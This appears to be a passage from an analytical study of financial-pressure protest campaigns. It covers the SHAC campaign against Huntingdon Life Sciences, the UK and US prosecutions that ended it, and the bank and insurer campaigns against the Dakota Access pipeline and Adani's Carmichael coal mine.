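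Shareholders fared much worse than the business did. By November 2001, the shares held by outside investors were worth about £5.1 million, according to Huntingdon Life Sciences' *Form 10-K/A* (2001). A low share price makes it harder to raise new money but doesn't force a laboratory to close.

The trade department, unlike a bank, had no customers to lose by helping Huntingdon. The company had warned that it would have to move its operations abroad if City firms kept withdrawing. Without a state bank account, its British laboratories might have shut while the American one carried on. SHAC could have called that a victory, but Huntingdon's customers would still have needed their tests.

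### Lawful protest or fear?

Gay, the marketing director, said in August 2000 that many banks had wanted Huntingdon's business, but the publicity that came with it put them off, "especially for the high street banks" (news story reposted by Indymedia UK, 2000). Lawful protest can create that kind of publicity.

Most other explanations involve fear. Phillips & Drew, HSBC, Barclays and Winterflood all left after threats, and Hewitt blamed Huntingdon's lack of a bank account on intimidation of bank staff. Huntingdon and the government had some reason to stress intimidation, because doing so strengthened the case for state help. But an anonymous company spokesman gave IR Impact much the same explanation without bitterness. He conceded that City firms had little money at stake and said that, once the threats became personal, he "in some respects" did not blame them for leaving.

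When a small protest made a firm drop Huntingdon, it probably worked only because the firm knew what had happened to other targets. One activist told Ellefsen and Busher about a champagne reception for investors in London, where about ten protesters turned up and one kicked over a table. The next day he read in the Financial Times that witnesses had been terrified, and the firm dropped Huntingdon. He was amazed that a small group could shout outside a powerful company for two hours and then read that it had cut ties. But Lewis believed that managers had the arsons and bombs in mind as soon as SHAC contacted them.

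This is the radical flank effect, the help or harm that a movement's militants bring to its moderates. In SHAC's first years the militants helped. Activists told Ellefsen and Busher that they saw the fear as an important part of the campaign, and news coverage probably magnified it. The effect of lawful protest is almost impossible to isolate, because an underground was always present alongside SHAC's protests. My best reading of the record is that publicity made the most visible banks hesitate, and fear drove the rest of the market away from Huntingdon.

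Customers are a partial exception. Orders weakened in late 2000, which the company blamed on both the threats and the doubt over its loan. Orders grew by 9 per cent in 2001, after the refinancing, although activists were still threatening people. A study could last up to three years, so a drug company had good reason to avoid a laboratory that might go bankrupt halfway through. Revenue rose slightly in both 2000 and 2001. It had fallen by 16 per cent in 1998, after the film and before SHAC existed, so Huntingdon seems to have lost more business from the exposure of cruelty than from the first two years of the campaign.

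### Why the violence stopped where it did

SHAC's activists killed nobody. Some British militants had sent letter bombs in the 1980s and 1990s, and Ellefsen and Busher argue that SHAC at first drew such militants towards less violent methods because those methods appeared to be working. As activists became less optimistic and the police response grew, the underground movement became more militant again, but attacks on people remained rare.

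Ellefsen and Busher attribute activists' restraint from serious violence partly to strategy. Organisers needed a large open campaign and expected that serious violence would lose them public sympathy and bring more repression. Moral beliefs also mattered. Activists had committed themselves to harming no animal, human or otherwise, though some interpreted this narrowly enough to allow arson. The argument is more convincing for the open campaigners than for the underground, because most of the twenty activists interviewed came from the open side. The interviewers also had not asked directly about restraint.

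The American evidence is more troubling, because luck may have prevented deaths there as much as restraint did. Lewis said that bombs had exploded at two Californian companies in 2003, and that the design of one made it deadlier to anyone nearby. The message that followed called customers and their families legitimate targets.

In 2004 militants outside the SHAC campaign stole the remains of a woman whose family bred guinea pigs for experiments, and refused to return the remains until the breeding stopped. The farm's owners eventually gave in. A former ALF prisoner called the theft a "master stroke" in the short term and a public relations disaster in the long term, and nobody repeated it. Public anger spread to SHAC. Militants had once made small protests frightening, but now they made peaceful campaigners look dangerous and helped bring on the government crackdown that ended the campaign.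 By then some activists had concluded that they needed the public on their side.

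## How police, prosecutors and governments ended the Huntingdon campaign

The bank account and insurance that the government provided kept Huntingdon open, but they did not protect people such as suppliers' managers from protesters outside their homes. For that, Britain relied at first on its ordinary laws.

### Injunctions and the first prison terms

Huntingdon won an injunction against SHAC under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, which let companies ask a civil court to limit where and how the people or groups covered by the order could protest. Anyone who broke such an order committed a crime and could go to prison. But activists could protest under another name. In March 2003 Kevin Kjonaas, the president of SHAC's American branch, discussed reviving an older group to take credit for protests. He preferred this to "making up other silly little groups" that injunctions would bind,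 according to *United States of America v. Darius Fullmer* (2009), the Third Circuit's ruling on the American organisers' appeal.

In November 2001 SHAC's three British founders went to prison for six months. The campaign continued without them, and some activists saw the crackdown as a reason to become more militant, the opposite of what the authorities wanted. One told Ellefsen and Busher that if shouting "Evil!" outside the laboratory got people arrested, "we may as well resort to more militant actions".

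Police arrested 124 animal-rights activists at demonstrations in 2004, up from 46 in 2003, according to drug-industry figures in CMS Law-Now's *New protection for businesses from animal rights extremists* (2005). The industry also counted 177 cases of property damage in 2004, almost three times as many as in 2002. Despite the rise in arrests, 42 companies cut their links with firms involved in animal research in the last three months of 2004.

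### The drug companies threaten to leave

Mills (2012), in *Assessing the challenge of policing animal rights extremism in the UK*, argues that the government had tolerated campaigns against small breeders and acted only when large drug companies threatened to leave the country. Mills worked in a national police unit at the time and interviewed its senior officers. One of them, Anton Setchell, said four or five big Japanese companies had withdrawn some of their operations, and others had told ministers they would go "unless you get a grip". SHAC had pressured suppliers to leave Huntingdon, and the drug companies' threats put similar pressure on the government to act against SHAC.

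In July 2004 Setchell became national coordinator for what the police called domestic extremism, so he had some reason to make the situation he inherited sound bad. But ministers evidently believed him. They approved £10 million a year, of which £2 million went to Setchell and £8 million to local forces that bid for it. The annual total was at least five times what the campaign had cost Huntingdon in 2001, although it also covered other animal-rights campaigns.

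By 2006 Setchell ran three national units, which advised companies, coordinated investigations and gathered intelligence. For about the first two years, the intelligence unit refused to share its files with Setchell's investigators because the investigators did not belong to Special Branch, the part of the police that dealt with political crime.

Rune Ellefsen, the criminologist who studied SHAC's restraint with Busher, distinguishes four forms of legal repression in the British response. One is "elite-initiated protest control", his term for pressure of the kind the drug companies applied. The other three are targeted criminalisation, which uses the criminal law against a particular movement; leadership decapitation, which removes its organisers; and extended incapacitation, which keeps them out of activism for years afterwards. These three roughly match the 2005 Act, the 2007 raids and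 the sentences that followed, respectively.

### What the 2005 Act forbids

Sections 145 to 149 of the *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005*, which came into force on 1 July 2005, were aimed at the method SHAC had used.

Section 145 makes it an offence to do or threaten something, with the aim of harming an animal research organisation, that is intended or likely to make someone break, end or refuse a contract. The act must be a crime, or a civil wrong that causes that person loss. The contract does not have to be with the laboratory. If activists smash a caterer's windows so that it will stop serving Huntingdon's bank, they commit the offence, so the law covers tertiary targets as well as secondary ones.

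Section 146 forbids threatening someone with a crime or a damaging civil wrong, mainly because of their connection with an animal research organisation, to make them do or stop doing something. The people protected include the organisation's employees, landlords, investors, customers and suppliers, and the customers and suppliers of those investors and suppliers. They also include the relatives, friends and personal acquaintances of all these people.

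Both offences carry up to five years in prison under section 147, and the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to any prosecution. Section 148 defines an animal research organisation, largely by the licences that animal experiments require. Section 149 lets ministers extend the offences to other kinds of organisation, but only after a series of similar acts against them.

A campaigner could still persuade a bank to break its contract with Huntingdon without committing the section 145 offence, which excludes acts that are unlawful only because they induce a breach of contract. Both offences also exempt trade disputes, which gave unions an exemption that animal-rights groups did not have. American law, by contrast, had restricted the union at J.P. Stevens more tightly than other boycotters.

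The barrister Benjamin Newton argued in *Off balance* that the Act had turned minor offences, and even purely civil wrongs, into a grave crime when they were directed at animal research. Trespass, for example, is usually a civil matter, but a sit-in that disrupted a supplier's business for a morning could now bring a prison sentence if the protesters meant to harm a laboratory and the sit-in was likely to make the supplier stop supplying it. Animal Aid and another campaign group had won an amendment that protected consumer boycotts, but Animal Aid still feared for people who handed out leaflets or used megaphones. In PharmaTimes' *New measures to curb animal extremists*, the Home Office minister Paul Goggins defended the offences by distinguishing lawful campaigning from intimidation and violence.

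The early cases support both sides. The first person convicted under the Act had attacked the property of Huntingdon's suppliers and got three years, a sentence that ordinary criminal damage law might also have justified. In September 2006, however, police in Gloucestershire arrested a woman under section 145 at a demonstration. Mills obtained records showing that the police settled her claim for £3,000.

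### The raids and the blackmail trials

Police sent 700 officers to raid 32 addresses in Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium on 1 May 2007. They arrested the three founders of SHAC and 27 other people. Prosecutors charged 15 of them with conspiracy to blackmail, which carries up to 14 years in prison.

In English law, blackmail is an unwarranted demand backed by menaces, made to gain something or to cause someone a loss, so the blackmailer need not receive any money. Mr Justice Butterfield, who sentenced the first seven defendants in January 2009, described how the campaign fitted this definition. SHAC contacted a company, explained what Huntingdon did and asked the company to stop trading with it. SHAC left the company alone if it agreed, but if it refused, SHAC published its details, and criminal attacks on the company and its employees followed.

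The prosecution therefore had to connect the open campaign with the secret one. It linked an "ostensibly lawful campaign of protest", a phrase quoted in *Militant Animal Rights Activity* (Monaghan and da Silva, 2023), with a criminal campaign carried out under the ALF's name. Butterfield called SHAC's claim to be a means of legitimate protest a "hypocritical sham pretence". Keith Cutler, the judge in a later trial, told defendants, "You are not going to prison for expressing your beliefs".

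Heather Nicholson received 11 years in prison, and Greg and Natasha Avery received nine each. The other four defendants in the first group received between four and eight years, bringing the group's total to 50. Six more defendants received sentences of between 15 months and six years, one of which was suspended. Courts also imposed anti-social behaviour orders, which restrict what a person may do after release. The three founders' orders last for life, and most of the others ran for five years.

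Only three of the thirteen were convicted under the 2005 Act. The longest sentences were for blackmail, which had been an offence for decades before SHAC. This weakens the claim that Britain needed new offences to remove the campaign's leaders, although the Act may still have had some value as a deterrent. Police forces seem to have lacked money and coordination with each other.

Prosecutors did not use terrorism charges. When Mills asked why, a government lawyer said it was hard to prove the ideological motive that such a charge requires. Mills found this strange, given the movement's decades of published philosophy. Ministers also never banned SHAC as a terrorist organisation, though they later banned Palestine Action as one.

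### How an American website became part of a conspiracy

Prosecutors in the United States had a narrower law, the Animal Enterprise Protection Act of 1992, which a research lobbyist quoted by BioEd Online called "really pretty antiquated". It punished people who set out to cause "physical disruption" to a business that used animals and who damaged property it used, or conspired to do so. It did not specifically cover attacks on the business's bank or insurance broker.

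In September 2004 prosecutors charged SHAC USA and six organisers, together known as the SHAC 7. A New Jersey jury convicted all of them on every count on 2 March 2006. Kjonaas was sentenced to six years in prison, and the other five to between roughly one and four and a half years. The court put SHAC USA on probation for five years and ordered just over $1 million in restitution.

The prosecution's central exhibit was SHAC's website. It published the names and home addresses of people connected with Huntingdon, reports of protests and vandalism, and calls to overload companies' computers and fax machines. Reports of crimes usually came with a disclaimer that anonymous activists had committed them. On appeal, the organisers argued that this content was political speech and that they could not be held responsible for other people's crimes.

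The Third Circuit held that much of SHAC's website was protected speech. Under the Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish someone for advocating a crime only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. SHAC could therefore organise protests at people's homes, within the limits of injunctions, and report crimes that had already happened. It could also republish a list of intimidation tactics, because the earliest crime that prosecutors tried to link to the list happened at least three weeks later.

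The calls for computer attacks were not protected speech under the *Brandenburg* test, because they told supporters when to act and supplied the means, and SHAC had acknowledged that the attacks were illegal. At trial, the government presented evidence that such attacks had crashed Huntingdon's systems twice and cost the company $465,000, mostly in lost business.

The judges also found that parts of the campaign amounted to true threats, which the First Amendment does not protect. At protests, activists displayed photographs of Brian Cass after his beating, with his injuries highlighted in red. Anyone whose name appeared on the website could read what had happened to earlier targets. This part of the ruling is the hardest for a campaigner to apply, because a report of past vandalism is protected on its own but may help prove a threat when the same organisation publishes the next target's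 address.

To convict the organisers of conspiracy, the government also had to prove that they had agreed to something unlawful. Under *Claiborne*, membership of SHAC was not enough. Nobody had recorded an explicit agreement, so the judges relied on circumstantial evidence. The organisers had planned illegal protests, attributed them to invented groups and used software to erase their hard drives. Phone records showed that, less than twelve hours after the bombing of a Huntingdon customer, Kjonaas had called the man later charged with it.

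The organisers could also call off the protests against a company, and did so once Kjonaas or his colleague Lauren Gazzola had written confirmation that it had dropped Huntingdon. SHAC needed this control because a supplier gains nothing by leaving if the harassment continues. But having it made it much harder to claim that strangers were responsible for the harassment. The judges held that publishing the targets' details, together with material that made their fears reasonable, was enough to support the website operator's conviction for helping others to stalk them.

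Joshua Harper's conviction is harder to defend. He had organised a branch in Seattle, praised militant tactics and explained in a speech how to jam fax machines. The judges accepted that his personal conduct "does not cross the line of illegality" and that punishing him for his speeches alone would be unconstitutional. They still upheld his conviction because his words and contacts could serve as evidence that he had joined the conspiracy.

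### The dissent and the new American law

Judge Fisher, one of the three appeal judges in *United States v. Fullmer*, would have overturned the convictions under the 1992 law. He agreed that the law was constitutional and that the evidence supported the convictions for stalking and telephone harassment. But the 1992 law at the time protected only animal enterprises and their property, and almost all the evidence concerned attacks on Huntingdon's lender, customer, insurance broker and auditor, none of which was an animal enterprise.

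The majority answered that harming these firms was a means of disrupting Huntingdon, so the attacks helped to prove what the organisers intended. The majority could also point to the attacks on Huntingdon's computers. Fisher thought the record contained too little evidence about these, and doubted that an electronic attack counted as a "physical" disruption. The dissent seems the better reading of the statute's wording. The disagreement mattered most to Andrew Stepanian and Darius Fullmer, because the jury had convicted them of nothing else.

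Congress had already closed the gap by the time of the appeal. The Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of November 2006 dropped the word "physical" and covers anyone who acts to damage or interfere with an animal enterprise. It forbids damaging the property of any person or firm connected with the enterprise. It also forbids threats, vandalism or harassment that intentionally put someone in reasonable fear of death or serious injury to themselves or close family. The British offences are broader in one respect, since they can apply to a civil wrong that damages no property and puts nobody in fear.

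### Why the campaign closed

The campaign continued after the arrests of 2007. A former organiser told Ellefsen and Busher that there were about 800 demonstrations worldwide in 2008. But police counts of both lawful and unlawful protest in Britain fell steadily from 2006 to 2010. Counter-terrorism officers raided more activists in 2012, some for offences as minor as spray-painting slogans. SHAC announced its end in September 2014, blaming an "onslaught of government repression". Courts sentenced two more activists as late as January 2018.

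The campaign most likely ended mainly because activists were imprisoned or feared prison. Jailing SHAC UK's leaders also left underground activists without direction. Fatigue and lack of success contributed, as Huntingdon was plainly not going to close. The wider animal-rights movement had turned against SHAC, and younger activists preferred to campaign for veganism.

The crackdown ended the campaign, but it came too late to explain Huntingdon's survival. The company came closest to closing in January 2001, more than three years before the national police units and four before the new offences. Policing probably made it easier to do business with Huntingdon later.

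### What escalation did to the people involved

According to *The Unintended Consequences of Escalated Repression* (Ellefsen, 2021), repression unintentionally made matters worse for the campaign's targets, radicalised some activists and discouraged lawful protest. The article traces sequences of action and reaction throughout the conflict, from 1999 to 2014.

Ellefsen and Busher's interviews and figures show how this could happen. One former organiser recalled that as the authorities clamped down on open protest, direct action increased and "became more serious". In the first three months of 2004, activists made threatening visits to the homes of 32 company directors, compared with 10 in the whole of 2003. The drug industry counted nine incidents with incendiary devices in Britain between 2005 and 2007. In 2009, after the main arrests, serious attacks on SHAC's targets rose substantially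 in mainland Europe, where police were less prepared.

We can't conclude from these numbers that repression caused the violence. Militancy had begun to rise in 2001, when Huntingdon's rescue disappointed activists who had expected to win, and the authorities were responding to attacks that had already happened. The activists' own accounts are stronger evidence that repression radicalised some of them. But in the longer run, it made most activists less militant. Another former organiser said they turned to gentler campaigning out of "massive blatant fear", and police figures show that lawful protest fell along with crime.

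The people targeted had good reason to want a crackdown. An executive at Marsh, Huntingdon's insurance broker, told the American jury about an email that asked how she would feel if someone cut open her son. The boy, who was seven, twice picked up a kitchen knife to protect the family. A colleague in another city moved house. Both testified that the protests stopped when Marsh dropped Huntingdon. If the state leaves people to protect themselves by dropping a client, it in effect lets harassers decide which companies can do business with each other.

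But the British response also affected people who had harassed nobody. Mills describes a 69-year-old retired physicist with no criminal record who joined a campaign to stop a power company from filling a lake with ash. The company obtained an injunction naming him. A national police unit then displayed the injunction on its website about domestic extremism, alongside Huntingdon's injunction against SHAC, and the unit's head refused to remove the physicist's name. Separately, a trial over an environmental protest collapsed in 2011 after an undercover officer from the national intelligence unit was exposed. Official inspectors later found that the unit had not adequately controlled its undercover operations.

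Mills, who worked inside the system, concludes that the police succeeded in reducing crime but sometimes failed to distinguish activists from extremists. This seems right, because the blackmail prosecutions targeted people who had organised intimidation, but the injunctions, databases and broad label of domestic extremism affected many others.

The Public Order Act 2023 later made it a crime to interfere with key national infrastructure, and in late 2025 the Home Office put forward regulations to extend the offence to the life-sciences sector. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, which is lower than under sections 145 and 146 of the 2005 Act. But prosecutors don't have to prove a threat, a separate crime or a civil wrong, so a protester could be guilty just for deliberately blocking the road into a laboratory.

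## Lenders to the Dakota Access pipeline and the Carmichael coal mine

Campaigns against two fossil-fuel projects reached lenders at different stages of financing. Seventeen banks had already signed a loan for the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States when protest peaked in late 2016. Campaigners against the Carmichael coal mine in Australia reached banks and insurers years before its owner, the Indian conglomerate Adani, had secured financing.

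### Dakota Access: protest after the loan

The Dakota Access pipeline runs 1,172 miles from North Dakota to Illinois, and a second line carries the oil on to Texas. The Texas company Energy Transfer led the project. In early August 2016 the developers said they had finished borrowing $2.5 billion and had sold almost 37 per cent of the project to Enbridge and Marathon, according to MPR News' *Bakken Pipeline financing complete, share sold to pay debt* (2016). The Dutch bank ING, one of the lenders, put the cost of both lines at $4.7 billion. AidData, a research group that tracks international finance, lists Citigroup's share of the loan as $235 million and six European banks' shares as $120 million each. The loan was due in August 2019.

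The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, whose reservation lies about half a mile from the route, feared for its drinking water. Its representatives set up a camp near the construction site in April 2016, and tens of thousands of people joined the protests that summer and autumn. BankTrack sent the lenders two open letters that November. Another 28 organisations signed the first and 505 signed the second.

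By then the banks had contracts to honour, but they had not yet paid out the whole loan. The developers still needed an easement from the US Army, a right to lay pipe under Lake Oahe. The Army refused it in December 2016, then agreed to grant it in February 2017, after Donald Trump became president. Rainforest Action Network's *RAN Statement on Final Loan Disbursements for Dakota Access Pipeline* (2017) put the unpaid part of the loan at $1.4 billion and said the easement cleared the way for the banks to release it. The lack of a government permit had therefore held up more than half of the loan for a few months.

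Three banks then sold their shares of the loan. ING announced its sale on 21 March 2017, followed by the Norwegian bank DNB on 26 March and the French bank BNP Paribas in April. Reuters' *French bank BNP sells its share in $2.5 B Dakota pipeline loan* (2017) called BNP Paribas the second bank to leave, apparently omitting DNB. AidData lists each bank's share as $120 million, which would make the three sales about 14 per cent of the loan. DNB would not confirm its figure, and Reuters (2017) cited a Norwegian newspaper that put the bank's lending for the pipeline at $331 million. The larger number may include credit to the companies behind the project.

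The banks gave different reasons for selling their shares of the Dakota Access loan. DNB (2017) said it wanted to signal that the affected indigenous people must be heard. BNP Paribas cited a long review, according to American Banker's *BNP Paribas sells stake in Dakota Access Pipeline*. ING had approached the tribe and offered either to keep its share and use what influence it had, or to sell. The tribe supported a sale.

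ING thanked the buyer of its share of the loan for letting it leave without breaking its contract, but did not name the buyer. DNB also refused to name its buyer. These buyers replaced the banks at no cost to the pipeline, because when a bank sells its share of a loan, the borrower owes the new lender the same sum on the same terms. If protest has made the share less attractive, the selling bank takes the loss. ING even kept some of the risk that the borrower would default.

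The developers completed the pipeline in April 2017, and it began commercial service on 1 June. The lenders' next real chance to refuse came when the developers had to refinance the loan, which they did by selling bonds. Greenpeace (2026), in a court brief asking for a new trial, describes the bonds as over-subscribed, meaning that investors wanted more than were on sale. Some banks may well have stayed away, but the developers raised the money without them.

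### What the delay cost

The best available estimates of the cost of delay come from Energy Transfer's lawsuit against Greenpeace, in which the company had an incentive to estimate high. The pipeline opened about five months late. The Texas Lawbook reported that Energy Transfer sought $350 million in damages associated with the delay, but this figure probably includes the suit's other protest costs. Energy Transfer calculated the cost of the delay itself as the profits it lost on contracts with firms that had booked space in the pipeline. The jury awarded $80.1 million for these lost profits, or about $16 million per month of delay. Greenpeace's lawyers argued that this was more than six times what Energy Transfer had requested for them, so even $80.1 million may be too high.

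The company also claimed that refinancing came 12 to 18 months late, and its expert calculated the extra interest and fees. Together with spending on public relations, these came to about $25 million, or 1 per cent of the loan, for Dakota Access LLC, which owns the pipeline. According to Greenpeace, the expert estimated the refinancing costs for the second line, to Texas, at no more than $2.57 million.

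If we accept everything the court has let stand for both delays, the total is about $130 million, less than 3 per cent of what the two lines cost to build. A company can bear that, particularly when most of it comes from revenue starting a few months late.

The banks also probably caused little of it. The Army's decision on the easement caused the five-month delay. According to minutes of Energy Transfer's board described at trial, the refinancing was late because of uncertainty over the tribe's lawsuit against the government. A federal court later canceled the easement and briefly ordered the pipeline to shut, so lenders had good reason to worry about that lawsuit regardless of what campaigners wrote to them.

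### From a racketeering claim to a $345 million judgment

Energy Transfer sued in federal court in August 2017, a few months after the oil began to flow. It accused Greenpeace, BankTrack and others of running a criminal enterprise under the federal racketeering law, which Congress wrote to fight organised crime, and asked for $900 million. The court dropped BankTrack from the case in 2018 because writing to banks elsewhere did not give a North Dakota court jurisdiction over a Dutch organisation. In February 2019 it dismissed the racketeering claim. The judge found that most or all of the allegedly false statements were "subject to debate, matters of opinion, or inconsequential", as quoted in Greenpeace's brief.

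That ruling left Energy Transfer free to bring its claims under state law, and the company did so in a North Dakota court a week later. EarthRights' *Excessive, Unreasonable and Extreme* (2026) says that 40 states have laws against SLAPPs (suits meant to silence critics) but North Dakota does not. EarthRights is not neutral, since it represented BankTrack in the federal case. The new suit accused three Greenpeace organisations of defaming the company, interfering with its business and being responsible for damage and disruption at the protests. Greenpeace Inc. runs campaigns in the United States, Greenpeace Fund raises money there, and Greenpeace International is based in the Netherlands.

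In March 2025, after a trial of more than three weeks, a jury in Morton County, where the protests had taken place, awarded almost $667 million in damages against Greenpeace. The National Sea Grant Law Center reported that the verdict was expected to bankrupt Greenpeace Inc. In October, Judge James Gion cut the award to $345 million. He threw out some of the property claims for lack of evidence, removed a second defamation award that duplicated the first, and disallowed all punitive damages for defamation, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Energy Transfer LP v. Greenpeace International*. He did not reduce the damages for business interference.

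Gion entered final judgment in February 2026, with interest at 11 per cent a year from the date of the verdict, which adds roughly $38 million a year while the case continues. On 2 November he refused a new trial. He was not persuaded that the jury had been biased, and he left the alleged legal errors for an appeal, according to North Dakota Monitor's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026). Greenpeace said it would appeal to the North Dakota Supreme Court. Energy Transfer said the ruling confirmed that Greenpeace was "responsible for the harm it caused".

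Greenpeace International has also sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands under a European directive against SLAPPs. *Greenpeace's Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances* (Drugmand, 2026) reported that the case was moving forward in June 2026. But the North Dakota Supreme Court had told Judge Gion in May to restrict the Dutch case, and in August he ordered Greenpeace International to withdraw any claim that the American suit had no legal basis. He also barred it from seeking compensation that would offset the verdict.

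### Which findings concerned the letters to banks

The judgment divides as follows, in millions of dollars, based on EarthRights' figures.

| Defendant | Defamation | Business interference | Protest damage and conspiracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenpeace Inc. | 16.7 | 47.7 | 151.4 | 215.8 |
| Greenpeace International | 16.7 | 47.7 | 0.9 | 65.2 |
| Greenpeace Fund | 16.7 | 47.7 | 0 | 64.4 |
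| All three | 50.0 | 143.1 | 152.3 | 345.4 |

The defamation finding rests on nine statements. Two appeared in BankTrack's letter of 30 November 2016. Greenpeace Inc. published the other seven on its websites and in the letter of 7 November, which it had also signed. The statements said that the pipeline crossed tribal land, that security forces had used violence against peaceful protesters, and that the company had deliberately desecrated burial grounds and other cultural sites.

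The dispute over whether the pipeline crossed tribal land depended largely on the meaning of "land". Energy Transfer argued, correctly, that the pipeline ran outside the reservation. Greenpeace replied that it had written "land", not "reservation", and that the tribe had never given up its treaty claim to the area. An archaeologist working for one of the company's contractors had agreed that the pipeline technically crossed tribal lands. The jury nevertheless found all nine statements defamatory.

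The case against two defendants, Greenpeace International and Greenpeace Fund, rested almost entirely on the 30 November letter to banks, which some 500 other organisations also signed. Greenpeace (2025), an earlier brief, quotes Gion's opinion that the jury had found Greenpeace International part of a conspiracy because of its signature on that letter "and little more". He held Greenpeace Fund liable only because Annie Leonard had signed for "Greenpeace USA". Leonard ran both American organisations and testified that she had signed for Greenpeace Inc. alone. The finding that the two defendants interfered with business also depended on the defamation, because business interference requires some other wrong and the jury did not find them responsible for any trespass or damage. Together they owe about $130 million, well over a third of the judgment.

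It is harder to say how much of the money compensates for anything the banks did. The defamation damages cover the late refinancing and the public relations costs. In its brief, Greenpeace ties the interference damages to the late permit, which had nothing to do with banks, but elsewhere in the brief it says the interference theory depended on banks ending their relationships with the company. EarthRights lists both the refinancing delay and the permit delay under interference. The $152 million for protest damage concerns the protests themselves, including training that Greenpeace Inc. had helped to fund.

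No banker testified. An Energy Transfer employee told the jury what bankers had said to him, which Greenpeace calls hearsay. The judge also excluded a report that investors had commissioned from an outside law firm, which Greenpeace wanted to use to explain the banks' decisions. The evidence that the letters influenced any bank therefore looks thin, and the company's own board minutes suggest they did not. However, Gion saw all the evidence and declined to find that the verdict was manifestly against the weight of it.

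When a bank leaves, campaigners usually claim credit and the company usually says it was hardly affected. In court, however, Energy Transfer had to prove that the letters had cost it a great deal, and Greenpeace had to argue that they had achieved nothing. Outside court, *Energy Transfer's SLAPP*, an article by Bigda on Greenpeace International's website, credits the movement with reshaping the standards for financing fossil fuels.

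After the verdict, campaigners can still lawfully ask a bank to drop a client. *Claiborne* protects that request, but it does not protect defamation. A company as prominent as Energy Transfer must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or had serious doubts about it, and Greenpeace says nobody proved this about any of its staff. If the judgment survives the appeal, campaigners will be safest if they check every factual claim in a letter to a bank before signing it. Many small organisations may decide not to sign at all.

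### Carmichael: refusal before the loan

Adani bought the rights to the Carmichael coal deposit in 2010. The deposit lies in Queensland's Galilee Basin, which had no working coal mine and no railway. Adani originally planned a mine producing up to 60 million tonnes a year and a railway of almost 400 kilometres to the port of Abbot Point, at a total cost of about A$16.5 billion. It needed outside money for nearly all of this, and campaigners had several years to approach potential funders. They argued that the coal would worsen climate change and that more shipping and dredging would damage the Great Barrier Reef.

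Banks began refusing in 2014, when Deutsche Bank said it would not finance the expansion of the port at Abbot Point. In April 2015 BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole and Société Générale ruled out financing coal projects in the Galilee Basin. That August, Standard Chartered and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia stopped advising Adani on the project, and soon afterwards National Australia Bank declined to take part. In April 2017 Westpac limited its lending for new coal mines to basins that already produced coal, which excluded Carmichael. Australia's resources minister, Matt Canavan, responded by suggesting that Queenslanders looking for a home loan try another bank.

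These banks had no contract to break and no loan to sell at a discount. If they refused, they gave up the fees and interest they might have earned and faced some political trouble, so the exit condition was much easier to meet than at Dakota Access. A bank's refusal also left the project short of money until someone else provided it.

Governments nearly financed the Carmichael project. The State Bank of India, which is state-owned, signed a memorandum in 2014 for a loan of up to US$1 billion, but no such loan is known to have followed. Adani also applied to an Australian federal fund for a loan of about A$900 million towards the mine's railway. Queensland's premier, Annastacia Palaszczuk, promised during the November 2017 state election to veto the loan, and did so after she won. Within days, Adani and the contractor Downer cancelled plans for Downer to build and run the mine, work worth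 about A$2 billion. Adani mentioned the veto when it announced the decision and said it would operate the mine itself.

The British government rescued Huntingdon, but no government did the same for the Carmichael project in Queensland. The campaign had made the project an election issue, and the state blocked public money that the federal government was willing to lend.

### A smaller mine, paid for by its owner

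On 29 November 2018 Lucas Dow, who ran Adani's Australian mining business, announced that the Adani group would pay for the whole project itself. The project would be much smaller, with the mine starting at 10 to 15 million tonnes a year and possibly growing later to 27.5 million. The first stage would cost about A$2 billion. Adani had already replaced the long railway with a line of about 200 kilometres that joined an existing network.

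The campaign then turned to insurers and contractors. Dozens of insurers said they would not cover the mine, and in 2021 Apollo, which had insured it through the Lloyd's market in London, said it would not renew the policy. The engineering firm GHD and the bus company Greyhound stopped working on the project. Adani still found other insurance and builders to finish the work.

Siemens is an exception among the suppliers. In December 2019 it agreed to provide signals for the railway, a contract worth less than €20 million to a company with annual sales of more than €80 billion. After protests in Germany, its chief executive, Joe Kaeser, reviewed the contract and kept it, saying that Siemens had to honour its commitments. The contract was small enough that Siemens should have been easy to persuade to drop it, but the campaign did not reach the company until a few weeks after it had signed. By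 then, withdrawing risked a reputation for abandoning customers, which could have cost Siemens far more than the contract was worth.

Adani shipped the first coal from Carmichael at the end of 2021. In its first years the mine produced around 10 million tonnes a year, about a sixth of the original plan.

The campaign does not account for the entire difference. Coal prices fell for several years after 2011, and the original scheme looked expensive even to people who had no objection to coal. Other companies' plans for large mines in the Galilee Basin also stalled. But an owner that had to find all the money itself would be likely to build a cheap first stage. If banks had been willing to lend several billion dollars, Adani would have had less reason to abandon the long railway, which only made sense with a very large mine. The banks' refusals probably helped shrink the project, along with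 the coal market and the Queensland veto, but nobody can say by how many million tonnes.

### Adani and Queensland respond

In 2020 Adani also sued Ben Pennings, a Brisbane campaigner whose group, Galilee Blockade, had urged people with inside knowledge of the project to pass it on. Adani said he had used confidential information to pressure its contractors. Judges twice refused to let Adani search his home without warning. In 2023 Adani dropped its claim for damages, and Pennings accepted court orders that restricted his use of its confidential information. The litigation had lasted three years, and Pennings could not easily afford it.

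Queensland's parliament passed a protest law in October 2019, after blockades of coal railways and Brisbane streets. The law bans protesters from using certain devices, such as steel tubes that hide their hands, to lock themselves in place in order to disrupt transport or business. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Police can also search people and vehicles for the devices. The law made blockades riskier, but campaigners could still write to banks and insurers, which had been the more damaging part of the campaign.

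### Replacement and partial success

Other investors easily replaced the banks that left Dakota Access, so the pipeline's capacity and route did not change. At most, the bank campaign helped slow a refinancing, and the three sales made banks more careful about later projects. Statistical studies of bank exits are relevant to the second effect. The permit was a much better target because only the government could issue it.

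At Carmichael, the mine's owner took the lenders' place. Campaigners find it harder to scare off a parent company than a bank, because the parent wants the project itself, but it can put only so much money into one mine. The replacement condition assumes that a company either can bear the price or can't. But a project that can be built in stages can also be shrunk until the owner can afford it.

A campaign to stop a project can partly succeed if the project can be built at a smaller scale. A pipeline is of little use until it is finished, so Energy Transfer had to find the rest of its money or lose most of what it had already spent. Adani could open a tenth or a sixth of its mine and still earn money from it. At 10 million tonnes a year, the mine produces 50 million tonnes a year less than Adani once hoped. But Adani now has a working mine and a railway to the coast, and it could pay for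 an expansion from the mine's profits without borrowing from a bank.

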